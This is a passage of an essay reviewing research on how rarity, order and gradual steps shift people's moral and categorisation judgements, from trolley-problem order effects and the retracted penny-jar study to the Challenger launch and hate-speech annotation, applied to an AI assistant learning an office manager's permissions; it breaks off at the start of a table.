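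If he is right, rarity has no special effect. Every case slightly shifts the next few verdicts, and in a stable mix these shifts go unnoticed because they average out. Recent cases also count for more in his equation, so the manager's old standard should return soon after clear violations do. Albrecht and Spektor consider it an open question whether the change is temporary or a lasting reorganisation of the category. Levari and colleagues report no follow-up after the session, so their experiments can't settle it. The difference matters to a learner because a temporary change would distort only one session's verdicts, while a lasting one would change the standard the learner is trying to infer from them.

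The speed of the questions may matter too. Wilson noticed that the effect was smallest in the ethics study, where proposals came about 5 seconds apart, compared with less than a second for the dots. In the experiment by Devine and colleagues, older adults took 2.4 seconds longer over each proposal than younger ones. The interaction estimate for ethics was 0.21 for older adults, which was not significant, and 1.19 for younger adults. Perhaps the influence of earlier cases fades within seconds, or people who answer slowly take more care. Devine and colleagues could not separate these explanations, and older adults might differ for some other reason. Either explanation would suggest a smaller effect for a manager who gets one request an hour than for one who clears a backlog of 200 in an afternoon.

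Older age does not fully protect people from the effect, however. In the dots task, the share of older adults who called the purplish dot blue rose from 30% to 58%. *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ammalainen and Eppinger, nevertheless describes some people, particularly older adults, as not susceptible.

These studies also leave open whether people come to see the cases differently or merely use the word differently. In one of Mühlbauer's tasks, people rated how similar colours were without sorting them into categories. Their ratings still depended on whether half or 90% of the colours came from one category, which suggests that the change is not only in how people use the word "blue". It is unclear whether the same is true of judgements about behaviour, such as handing out a plant that causes itching.

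### A failed replication

Experiments on judgements about people's bodies have had mixed results. *Changes in the Prevalence of Thin Bodies Bias Young Women's Judgments* (Devine, Germain and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 419 young women classified computer-generated images of women's bodies as overweight or not overweight. As thin bodies became more common, the women began to call some bodies overweight that they would otherwise have considered normal. The interaction estimate was 3.85. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that replicates psychology studies, repeated the experiment in 2024 with 201 women and obtained an estimate of 0.53, which was not significant.

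Clearer Thinking blames a flaw in the design. The original researchers had set the boundary between "thin" and "overweight" images at a body mass index of 19.79, which is near the bottom of the normal range. The women's standard turned out to be most likely to shift on bodies with an index between about 23 and 32, all of which were in the "overweight" half. That half supplied only 6% of the images by the end, so the women saw very few of these bodies.

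For this reason, Clearer Thinking doesn't treat the failed replication as strong evidence against the effect. That seems a little generous, because the original experiment had the same flaw and still produced a large estimate. Too few informative images should also make an estimate imprecise, but the two results differ by more than their reported uncertainty allows, with the replication's interval (−0.38 to 1.43) entirely below the original's (3.10 to 4.61). A fair conclusion is that rarity may affect judgements of body size, but the original estimate of how much is unreliable.

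Devine, Germain and colleagues, in *Changes in the Prevalence of Muscular, but Not Thin, Bodies*, found that young men's judgements shifted when muscular bodies became more common, but not when thin ones did. Albrecht and Spektor therefore oversimplify when they describe the effect as present in judgements of women's bodies and absent in judgements of men's. Their broader suggestion, that the effect depends on what people have learned to care about, is compatible with this finding. If they are right, the manager's standard might drift for requests that involve confidentiality and stay fixed for those that only affect tidiness. A learner that measured her drift on one kind of request could not assume the same drift on the other.

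### A simulated judge that moves the other way

Unlike the students, the small neural network that Albrecht and Spektor trained became worse at recognising the rare category, and missed about two in five of its members. The network was recurrent, meaning that it carried information forward from one input to the next, and it classified numbers between 0 and 1 as low or high. It learned first from 500 numbers spread evenly over that range, and then from another 500, nine in ten of which came from the lower half. Changing the network's size or the length of its training made no qualitative difference.

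Suppose a company simulates the manager with a network of this kind, and the simulated manager becomes too lenient as violations get rarer. The company might then treat the real manager's borderline approvals as refusals. But if she resembles the students, she has been getting stricter all along, and the correction makes the learned rule stricter still. Replacing her with the network would bring a different danger, because a network that misses two in five of the remaining violations lets the assistant commit them, whereas a person whose concept has expanded forbids some harmless things.

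The comparison between the network and people may not be quite fair. Albrecht and Spektor tested the network without feedback and liken it to people who receive none, but it had been trained on correct labels. People who are told the right answers also become more reluctant to report a rare category, and in the shapes experiment of Lyu and colleagues, those who began with feedback did not expand their concept when the feedback stopped. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine could therefore come from whether the judge had ever been given the correct answers.

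We also cannot infer from this network how a large language model would behave. Albrecht and Spektor caution that more complex systems might show the human pattern, and language models learn from much human writing as well as from labelled examples. A developer who wanted to use one in place of the manager could test it on Levari and colleagues' public set of ethics proposals, with a stable share of unethical proposals and with a falling share, and compare its rejections with the students'.

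## Experiments that change the order of moral cases

The prevalence experiments changed which cases people saw, but other experiments change only the order of the cases. Most of them use *trolley problems*, imaginary emergencies in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. In Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading towards five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side-track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the only way to stop the boxcar is to push a heavy man into its path. Most people accept flipping the switch but object to pushing the man.

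In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of cases like these in different orders. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale of moral goodness and badness. Philosophers rated Push and Switch the same 54% of the time when Switch came first and 73% of the time when Push came first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for non-academics. People who saw Push first usually condemned it and then often condemned Switch too, whereas those who saw Switch first tended to accept it but still objected to Push.

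Philosophers took part because defenders of philosophical intuition had argued that trained experts might be immune to the irrelevant details that swayed ordinary people's verdicts in earlier studies. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, this "expertise defense" left experimenters with the burden of proof. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results count against the defense. Even among philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics, the share who rated the cases equally rose from 50% to 75% when Push came first.

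The direction of the effect conflicts with some models of a moving criterion. Adaptation-level theory predicts contrast, in which a severe case makes the next one look milder, so Push should have made Switch more acceptable. Instead, Push made Switch look worse, which is assimilation. One possible reason is that people readily compare Push and Switch because they are obviously two versions of one problem, whereas the proposals in the mock ethics board had little to do with one another.

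Order had a different effect on other pairs. One compared snatching a life vest from a drowning person with failing to offer one. Philosophers rated the two equally 38% of the time when the act came first and 25% when the omission came first. In a similar pair about oxygen, the effect was reversed, with equal ratings 17% of the time when the act came first and 29% when the omission came first. So a designer who knows that order matters still can't predict which way it will shift verdicts on a new pair of cases.

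### Rules worked out from verdicts

A learner might put cases to the office manager first and then ask for her general rules, since one rule settles hundreds of cases and the rules seem to offer a check on her verdicts. Agreement between the rules and the verdicts will prove very little if she works out the rules from the verdicts she has just given, because any effect of order will spread to the rules.

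Suppose the assistant asks the judge whether it may email the salary list to an outside accountant, and whether it may give the accountant access to a folder that happens to contain the list. If the email comes first, she refuses, notices that sharing the folder would have the same result, and refuses that too. Her rule is that salaries never leave the company. If the folder comes first, she allows it and then refuses the email, so her rule is that the assistant may not send salaries out but may share folders that include them. The assistant then applies whichever rule she reached to the whole drive.

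Schwitzgebel and Cushman found something similar among philosophers. At the end of the session, they asked whether killing one person as a means of saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, the standard justification for accepting Switch and rejecting Push, it is worse. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first.

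The order of a second pair of cases widened the gap. That pair concerned *moral luck*, where two people behave equally badly, for example by driving drunk, but only one causes a death. Although everyone had seen the same cases by the time they answered, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs came in the order that encouraged unequal ratings, compared with 28% when both came in the order that encouraged equal ratings. Among the ethics specialists, the figures were 62% and 29%.

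Cushman and Greene (2011), in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, fit this result into a general account in which people build explicit moral principles from their intuitive verdicts on particular cases. They think people reject some principles that fit their verdicts. For instance, people who realise that physical force influenced their verdicts often reject it as morally irrelevant. So asking the manager to state her rule might also lead her to reconsider a verdict, if the rule looks bad to her.

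However, the effect on principles was very uneven. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) lists the results for three principles in each group. The table gives the percentage who endorsed each principle under the two orders, and an asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Principle | Orders compared | Non-academics | Other academics | Philosophers | Ethics specialists |
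|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect | Side effect first / means first | 46 / 53* | 51 / 55 | 62 / 46* | 59 / 40 |
| Different outcomes by chance deserve different punishments | Good luck first / bad luck first | 20 / 20 | 18 / 18 | 29 / 45* | 38 / 38 |
| Killing is worse than letting die | Two orders of the vest and oxygen cases | 52 / 44* | 59 / 53 | 54 / 58 | 56 / 56 |

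Only four of the twelve differences were significant, and non-academics moved in the opposite direction to philosophers on double effect. In his own summary, Schwitzgebel says non-philosophers' answers on that principle were unrelated to order, and suggests that many of them didn't connect an abstract question with cases they had seen much earlier. If so, the risk would be greatest with a judge who is good at connecting cases to principles, such as a manager who also writes the company's policies.

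### Expertise and time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then looked for conditions that would shrink the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and the victim falls into the path of the boxcar. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared.

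These participants spent longer on the cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first one instead of 49. They also gave the two acts equal ratings less often, 39% of the time instead of 54%. Reflection changed their verdicts but didn't detectably reduce the influence of order. Across all participants, equal ratings of Push and Switch rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when Push came first. Equal ratings of Drop and Switch rose from 46% to 70%.

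The order of the cases affected philosophers' ratings no less than those of other academics, and the study was large enough that it would probably have detected even a small difference. The effect was no smaller among the philosophers who already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect (about 77%), those who reported having had a stable opinion about them beforehand (40%), or those who claimed expertise (20%). Among professors specialising in ethics, equal ratings rose from 26% to 56%, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. The difference between these two groups was not significant, and the comparison included only 99 ethics specialists.

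Schwitzgebel and Cushman say these results surprised them, and they still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist the effect. The office manager's years of handling payroll may give her expertise that the philosophers lacked. But the study suggests that asking her whether her views are settled isn't enough, because many of the philosophers thought theirs were and the order of the cases still affected their judgments.

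The 2015 study did not reproduce the effect of order on principles. Philosophers endorsed double effect 59% of the time when Switch came first and 62% when Push or Drop did. The confidence interval excludes the 16-point effect found in 2012, at least under the new conditions, which included the reflection instructions and left out the moral luck cases. Only 66 philosophers who did not know about the earlier research took part in conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle whether the original effect was real. For now, the evidence that order changes people's rules is much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts.

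The choice of cases, as opposed to their order, did affect some principles. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had seen Push endorsed double effect, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop. The doctrine treats Push and Drop alike, because both use the victim's death as a means. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think that physical contact made Push seem much worse than Switch, and that people then adopted the doctrine as a convenient explanation. Similarly, a manager could adopt a rule about confidentiality after hearing a lurid example, even though something else in the story had bothered her.

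### A small shift near the line

The effect on Switch seems to be real. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* lists several studies in which people judged Switch less permissible when it came after Push. A post on the Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts the solid record of framing research with the failed replications of priming studies, which were also supposed to show that judgements are easy to sway.

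The effect isn't very large, though. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, point out that in the 2012 study, seeing Push first shifted the average rating of Switch by half a point, less than 10% of the seven-point scale. They ask whether moral reasoning could explain changes such as the rejection of slavery, and a half-point shift does little to explain changes of that kind. In the 2015 study, the shift was twice as large, with the average rating of Switch going from 3.2 when it came first to 4.2 when it came second. On that scale, 4 means neither good nor bad, so the average moved from mildly good to mildly bad.

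How much a shift matters to a learner depends on how close the case is to the criterion. The 2015 figures imply that people's ratings of Switch had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If ratings follow a normal curve with that spread, a half-point shift in the average rating, centred on the line between "allowed" and "forbidden", moves about 12% of people across it. The same shift centred two points from the line moves about 6%. The effect is therefore largest for the doubtful cases that an efficient learner tends to choose.

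There are also good reasons not to apply these numbers to an office. Rehren and Blunden note that many moral psychologists distrust generalisations from trolley problems to everyday morality, and the manager's decisions don't involve choosing who dies. Demaree-Cotton cites research outside ethics in which framing effects weakened or vanished when people held strong attitudes, had a personal stake or faced extreme options. On that evidence, framing should affect a manager's verdict on emailing the payroll to a stranger less than her verdict on an old draft.

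### Refusals spread further than approvals

Judging Push first affects people's ratings of Switch much more than judging Switch first affects their ratings of Push. In the 2015 study, the average rating of Push was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, less than a third of the shift for Switch. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, found the same asymmetry in older experiments. In one of them, 94% of people accepted Switch when it came first and 78% accepted it after Push, while 46% accepted Push in one order and 48% in the other.

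Wiegmann and colleagues tested the asymmetry with a chain of five cases that ran from Push, through three intermediate versions, to a standard switch case. Fifty people read the cases in this order or the reverse and rated from 1 to 6 whether the person in the story should act. The switch case averaged 4.08 when it came first, with 17 of 25 people approving of the action, and 2.68 when it came last, with 17 of 25 disapproving. Push averaged 2.16 in both orders. With only 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small shift in Push like the one in the 2015 study.

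Of the 20 people who began by rejecting Push, 17 still disapproved when they reached the switch case, whereas 11 of the 17 who began by approving the switch case disapproved by the time they reached Push. Wiegmann and colleagues believe that the small differences between neighbouring cases made the effect unusually strong, but they didn't compare the full series with one that went straight from Push to the switch case.

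In this experiment, it was mainly refusals that spread. This contradicts the simple precedent model, in which only approvals spread, and only partly fits the memory-and-contrast model, which treats approvals and refusals alike. Wiegmann and colleagues also had 100 other people judge one case each, and their ratings were close to those of the people who started with the switch case. If the manager behaved the same way, an assistant that began with its worst cases would make her stricter, while one that began with its mildest would get roughly the verdicts she gives to isolated requests.

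Wiegmann and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the asymmetry. People may feel more need to justify a prohibition than a permission, as when we tell a child why they may not play with knives but not why they may breathe. Someone who rejects Push may therefore form a principle such as "you must not kill an innocent person" and apply it to later cases, whereas someone who accepts Switch has no principle to carry over. Alternatively, Push may provoke a strong emotion that keeps verdicts on it fixed and influences later ones. The researchers could not separate the two explanations. If the first is right, an assistant that asks the manager to justify each refusal could be leading the manager to refuse more of the later cases.

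### Whether a changed verdict is a mistake

The act in Switch is the same whether or not Push comes before it. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong therefore takes order effects as evidence that moral intuitions are unreliable. If a person would call an act wrong after one order and acceptable after another, at least one verdict must be false. He argues that this happens in many circumstances and that we ought to know it does. In those circumstances, he says, an intuition is justified only if we can infer it from something else we believe.

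Demaree-Cotton replies that it matters how often the verdict would have changed. In one of her examples, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling, either to a stranger or to a friend. The lie to the friend was judged worse by 88% of people when the stranger's case came first, and by 66% when the friend's came first. From this difference of 22 percentage points, she infers that 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order. The average is about 80% across the significant effects in her survey, which covers wording as well as order. That leaves about 20% of answers that would have changed, well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is too high for a belief to be justified.

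Her calculation is probably too generous, because it assumes that order pushes everyone in the same direction. If some people move the other way, the changes partly cancel out in the group averages. Figures of 88% and 66% could result from anywhere between 22% and 46% of people changing their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue for a similar reason that comparisons between different groups can't give an accurate estimate. They tested four types of framing effect within the same people, and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgements are unreliable. But some changes in this design may not be due to framing, because people sometimes change an answer when asked again, whatever the order.

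Demaree-Cotton raises two further worries. First, several influences might act on one verdict at once. If three acted independently and each left 80% of verdicts unchanged, only about 51% would stay the same under all three, though she knows of no research on how such influences combine. Second, an average change rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of people are swayable every time and the rest never are. The second worry matters more to the assistant than to a philosopher assessing intuitions in general, because the assistant has only one manager and needs to know which group that manager is in.

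The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar interpret the same data more favourably. They think people dislike treating like cases differently. A person who has condemned Push sees no morally relevant difference between it and Switch, so she gives up the response that seems less tenable. On this view, the changed verdict comes from reasoning and might be better than the one she would have given without seeing Push.

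Rehren and Blunden object that the experiments Campbell and Kumar cite never tested for such reasoning, and that evidence supports other explanations. Horne, Powell and Spino attribute the effect to asymmetric belief updating, in which people revise their beliefs more after one case than after the other. Wiegmann and Waldmann think people transfer a salient causal structure from one case to the next. After Push, for example, the path from the bystander's act to the victim's death may stand out in Switch as well.

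The 2012 results on principles are also hard to explain by consistency reasoning. Both groups of philosophers had seen all the cases before they considered double effect, so reasoning towards consistency would probably have brought their answers closer together. But that finding didn't recur in 2015, so the objection is now weaker. The experiments may also have hidden some of the reasoning. Wiegmann and colleagues' computer program didn't let people revise earlier ratings, so someone who approved the switch case and changed their mind on reaching Push couldn't show it.

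What the assistant should do with the salary list also depends on which explanation is right. If the manager refused to share the folder because she had reasoned from the email, her refusal deserves more weight than the permission she would have given without thinking of the email. If the email merely drew her attention to where the salaries would end up, the assistant could tell her this whichever request came first, and see whether her verdict still depended on the order.

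## Experiments on gradual steps and abrupt jumps

Wiegmann and colleagues used a chain of five trolley cases. People who started with the switch case and worked up to Push rejected Push as firmly as people who started with Push. This doesn't fit the popular idea of a slippery slope, in which people accept in small steps what they would have refused outright. If that idea were right, an assistant could get the payroll from an office manager by first asking for the staff phone list, then the holiday calendar, then the overtime records, with each request going only slightly beyond what she had just allowed.

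Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009) is the best-known experimental support for the idea, but Bazerman no longer stands by the result. The design is still worth describing because it would have left the main question open even if the result had held up.

### Pennies in a jar

In the first of four studies, 76 people, most of them students, looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. In each round they saw an estimate of the money in the jar. They could reject it, or approve it by signing a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of the estimate's value if they approved it and nothing if they rejected it. The computer checked about one decision in ten, and participants lost $5 if it found they had approved an estimate outside the 10% limit.

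The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round, passing the 10% limit in round 4 and reaching $14 in round 11. From round 11, everyone saw the same estimates. The table gives the published share of participants who approved them.

| Round | After a gradual rise | After an abrupt jump |
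|---|---|---|
| 11 | 26% | 3% |
| 12 | 61% | 24% |
| 13 | 53% | 29% |
| 14 | 61% | 32% |
| 15 | 50% | 21% |
| 16 | 61% | 37% |

Over the six rounds, approval averaged 52% in the gradual group and 24% in the abrupt one. Gino and Bazerman suggest that people use what they have already accepted as the benchmark for the next act, much as the manager does in the precedent model. They also think people partly fail to notice a slow change. They imagine an accountant who approves a client's honest statements for three years and then sees the client break the law in the fourth. They believe the accountant would be much less likely to refuse to sign that year's statements if the client had instead stretched the rules a little further each year.

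Some of the published figures fit this explanation poorly. Approval in the gradual group more than doubled between rounds 11 and 12, even though the estimate fell by a cent. Each round had a different photograph, so perhaps the jar in round 11 looked emptier. In the abrupt group, approval rose from 3% to 37% while the estimates stayed at $14, so people seemed to come to accept a large overstatement without small steps leading up to it. Gino and Bazerman thought these people might have got used to the overstatements or begun to doubt their own judgement.

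The second possibility matters because people can't count the pennies in a photograph. In the second study, 74 people approved or rejected estimates for twelve rounds and then made their own. Those who had seen the gradual rise put the sum at $11.14 on average, against $10.23 for the others. Part of the published shift may therefore have been a change in what people believed about the jar rather than in how much exaggeration they would tolerate. That change can't explain the whole shift, since $14 is still about 26% more than $11.14.

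It is also unclear how far the approvers thought of a high estimate as wrongdoing. Gino and Bazerman asked 36 other people to rate some of the same estimates, and the less accurate an estimate seemed, the less ethical they considered it, but the correlation was only 0.43. Some approvals may also have been financial bets. Signing for a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and the average fine was 50 cents (a tenth of $5), so if approvers kept their 4% when they were fined, signing for a known falsehood paid slightly better than rejecting it. This incentive was the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

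A bigger problem is that the two groups differed in more than the size of the steps. Before round 11, the gradual group had seen estimates that averaged $11.80, seven of them outside the limit, while the abrupt group had seen only accurate ones. A judge whose limit shifts towards the estimates she sees would produce a gap in the same direction. Suppose her limit starts at $11 and moves a tenth of the way towards each estimate. It would be about $11.75 after the ten gradual rounds and about $10.35 after ten accurate ones. To show that the small steps themselves made a difference, the experiment would have needed another group that saw the gradual group's ten estimates in a scrambled order.

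### What became of the result

Bazerman posted a statement about the penny-jar paper in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and that he had not had the raw data and did not have the data needed to reproduce the published results.

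In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) reported evidence of fraud in four other papers that Gino co-wrote. An investigation at Harvard, where Gino was a professor, concluded that she had committed research misconduct, which she denies.

A second joint paper by Gino and Bazerman, published in 2010, examined whether people judge a decision as less ethical when chance makes it turn out badly. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, repeated one of its studies, and their main preregistered analysis did not confirm the original finding. Bazerman co-authored the replication and has withdrawn his support for the 2010 paper too.

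In his statement about the pennies, Bazerman doesn't say which of the four studies the replicators repeated, and he gives no figures, so they may have found no effect at all or one much smaller than the published one. A failed replication also can't show that people never slide down a slope of this kind. But only the original data supported the published gap of 28 percentage points, and Bazerman cannot reproduce it from data of his own. It seems best to give those numbers no weight and look for other evidence.

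### Auditors and other onlookers

Gino and Bazerman designed the payments in the penny-jar task to resemble those of auditors, so auditors are the obvious people to test. In *Why financial executives do bad things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2021) had auditors evaluate financial executives' decisions about reporting earnings. In some versions, the executive was already on a slippery slope of smaller indiscretions. The auditors did not react to these earlier indiscretions. They did see a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone, so they were paying attention to the circumstances.

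This counts against the effect in experienced onlookers, though not decisively. Auditors could get used to gradual steps, or they could recognise a familiar pattern and become more suspicious. If some did the first and others the second, the average might not change. The auditors were also assessing risk, whereas the office manager gives permission and may feel bound by the permissions she has already given.

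The remaining evidence on onlookers is mostly unfavourable as well. Approaching Push in gradual steps did not change the verdict on it, and in Levari and colleagues' dot studies the effects of gradual and abrupt changes did not clearly differ. The main support comes from Corner and colleagues' work on how categories stretch to include similar items, but stretching a category is quite different from approving an act that the same person would have rejected at the outset.

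### People who do the cheating themselves

Much of the research on slippery slopes concerns people's own misconduct and is not evidence about judges. *The Slippery Slope* (2015), by David Welsh and colleagues, reports four studies in which people had repeated chances to cheat. In one task, people solved number puzzles for rewards that increased over three rounds, and they lied more as the rounds went on. Welsh and colleagues attribute this increase to *moral disengagement*, the excuses that let people stop applying their own standards to what they do. People were less likely to cheat increasingly when they were put in a cautious frame of mind, focused on avoiding mistakes. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites the same work for the claim that gradual changes encourage disengagement more than abrupt ones do.

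The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* introduces these studies with the fraudster Bernard Madoff, who told *Vanity Fair* that such things begin with taking a few hundred or a few thousand. The example is vivid, but Madoff had an obvious reason to describe his $18 billion fraud as starting small.

Four experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues found the opposite. People were more likely to take part in serious corruption when the chance came all at once than when it built up in steps, as the journalist Tom Jacobs describes in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. So even for people's own conduct, small steps don't reliably lead to worse behaviour than a single large one.

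Whether cheating escalates seems to depend on how people are paid. Garrett and colleagues paid people for one randomly chosen round of a long task, and lying increased as the task went on. Effron and colleagues paid for all 20 rounds, and lying fell while many rounds remained, then rose when people knew they had one last chance. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements directly. The 76 students threw virtual dice for 20 rounds and wrote down the first throw of each, with higher numbers earning more. They believed nobody could check their reports, but the program recorded the true results. The share of students who lied rose throughout when one random round was paid, but rose and then fell when every round was paid.

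The total amount of lying did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. Wu and colleagues required both of their fitted curves to start at zero, which builds in an initial rise, so the later rounds are more informative. In two further experiments, they paid people for every round but varied how satisfied people were with their pay. Lying kept escalating among dissatisfied people but stopped escalating among satisfied ones. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a kind of moral balancing, in which people allow themselves a moderate amount of dishonesty and stop once they have earned enough.

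An office manager usually gains nothing from allowing one more deletion, so it isn't clear what would correspond to satisfaction with pay in her case. But she still takes part, because she gives the assistant permission to delete the file and may have to defend that decision. The people with the jar likewise took part by accepting estimates, and Gino and Bazerman defined the misconduct in their studies as accepting an exaggerated estimate and profiting from it. If the excuses people make for their own behaviour drive escalation, a manager could make similar excuses for her approvals.

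Mulder and van Dijk (2020), in *Moral Rationalization Contributes More Strongly to Escalation of Unethical Behavior*, tested whether excuses have this effect. They note that Welsh and colleagues had only measured people's excuses alongside their cheating, and that people inclined to cheat might also tend to make excuses. In their first experiment, 373 people imagined a business trip to China on which they and three other diners each paid €10 of a €40 restaurant bill. Some imagined claiming back their own €10 and others the full €40. They then wrote either a defence of claiming the whole bill or an argument against it, and said how inclined they would be to claim the whole of a similar bill in Jordan.

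People who had written the defence were about 1.1 points more inclined to do so on a seven-point scale. This was equally true of those who had imagined an honest claim the first time, so in this experiment arguing for the act made people more willing to commit it whether or not they had anything to excuse. Mulder and van Dijk conclude from their three experiments that rationalising past misconduct causes escalation, especially in people who care less about being moral. In the first experiment, that difference between people was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

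The expense claims were imagined, but the finding suggests that an assistant should avoid asking the manager to explain each approval, even to learn her reasons. She would be writing defences of permissiveness, which could lead her to approve more, just as asking her to justify refusals could lead her to refuse more.

### The *Challenger* launch

Laboratory sessions last about an hour and put no lives at risk. The best-known account of a standard loosening over years comes from the history of the space shuttle. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

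In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decisions about that joint back through earlier flights. The design allowed for no damage to the O-rings, but engineers found that hot gas had eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They analysed the damage, decided that the joint had a margin of safety and a second ring as backup, and classed the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. She found that managers had largely followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find them breaking the rules under pressure to launch.

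This looks a lot like the precedent model, but two features of the history complicate the comparison. First, every safe return gave the engineers information. They may have kept the same standard throughout, something like "don't fly if the joint could fail", while becoming more confident that it wouldn't. In that case, they changed their beliefs about the joint and were wrong, much as the manager would be wrong about deletion if she had misunderstood the company's backups.

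The forecast on the night before the Challenger launch was far colder than anything in the shuttle's record. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over the engineers' objections. The engineers, who knew the joint best, had been through all the earlier small steps but still objected to this large one.

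In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan's emphasis on culture left out power, since managers had overruled people who could see the danger. If Perrow is right, the final decision is better evidence of who was allowed to apply a standard than of a drifting standard. Vaughan's account of the earlier flights could still be right, because the engineers themselves took part in accepting the damage in those years.

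In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. The investigating board found that NASA had seen foam strikes on many flights and had come to treat them as a maintenance problem. This is a second case of the pattern Vaughan described, but it is not independent of the first, because it happened in the same organisation and Vaughan worked with the board.

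A history like this can show how people reasoned at each step, with real stakes and over a longer period than any experiment could cover, but not what the same engineers would have decided if the worst damage had appeared on the second flight. Engineers also often find that a part wears more than its designers expected, study it, and rightly conclude that it is safe, and nobody holds an inquiry when nothing goes wrong. Because we mostly hear about gradual acceptance when it was a mistake, we don't know how often that happens.

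### An assistant that keeps asking for more

If we set aside the penny-jar results, none of these experiments shows a person approving, after a series of small steps, an act they would have refused if asked about it directly. So a designer shouldn't assume that a manager's standards will shift as an assistant moves from the phone list to the payroll. But the null results don't show that the sequence is safe either, because they come from auditors assessing fraud and small groups rating trolley cases, none of whom had to live with their own earlier permissions for months.

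The risk is probably greatest where severity is hard to see. A manager knows that salaries are more sensitive than phone numbers, but she may have little idea how many client records a folder contains. If each request covers slightly more records than the last, she has little except her previous answers to judge it by. The assistant could tell her how many records each request covers.

An adequate experiment would need at least three groups of judges. One would get the severe request directly, one would reach it in small steps, and one would see the same steps in a scrambled order. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the earlier requests made any difference, and comparing the last two would show whether their order did. It would also help to ask the judges what they believed the act would do, to distinguish a change of belief from a change of standard. If 24% of people approved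 the request when they met it directly and 38% approved it after the steps, half the gap that Gino and Bazerman published, the experimenters would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 38 in the original study.

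## Order and inconsistency in the labelling of harmful content

AI developers pay workers, called annotators, to do large-scale labelling of harmful content, such as marking posts as hateful or rating how harmful a request is. They then train models on the answers. An annotator is a judge like the office manager, but has less at stake, and the developer combines each annotator's answer with those of others.

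*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the structure of a labelling task affects the labels. About 1,000 annotators labelled the same 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports that these annotators coded 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, 39.3% when it came second, and 41.3% when both labels were on one screen.

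Order probably explains only part of the gap. Slides from the same project, Eckman, Beck and colleagues' *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), show that the questions branched. Annotators who began with hate speech were asked about offensive language only if they answered "no". Those who began with offensive language were asked about hate speech only if they answered "yes", so anyone who thought a tweet was hateful but not offensive had no chance to label it hateful. The quickest way to finish a tweet was to answer "yes" when hate speech came first and "no" when offensive language did. Kern and colleagues cite survey research in which people gave false answers to avoid further questions. The published shares fit this explanation, since they imply that annotators gave neither label to about 27% of tweets when offensive language came first, compared with 18% when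 hate speech did.

Branching, a simple kind of adaptive questioning, can change which judgments are recorded without changing anyone's standard. Suppose the assistant asks the manager whether a request involves anything sensitive and, only if she says yes, asks whether to forbid it. It may record fewer prohibitions than if it had always asked the second question.

Kern and colleagues ran a larger experiment without the branching. They randomly assigned 917 annotators to five designs and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets in each design. The table gives the percentage of labels that were positive.

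| Design | Hate speech | Offensive language |
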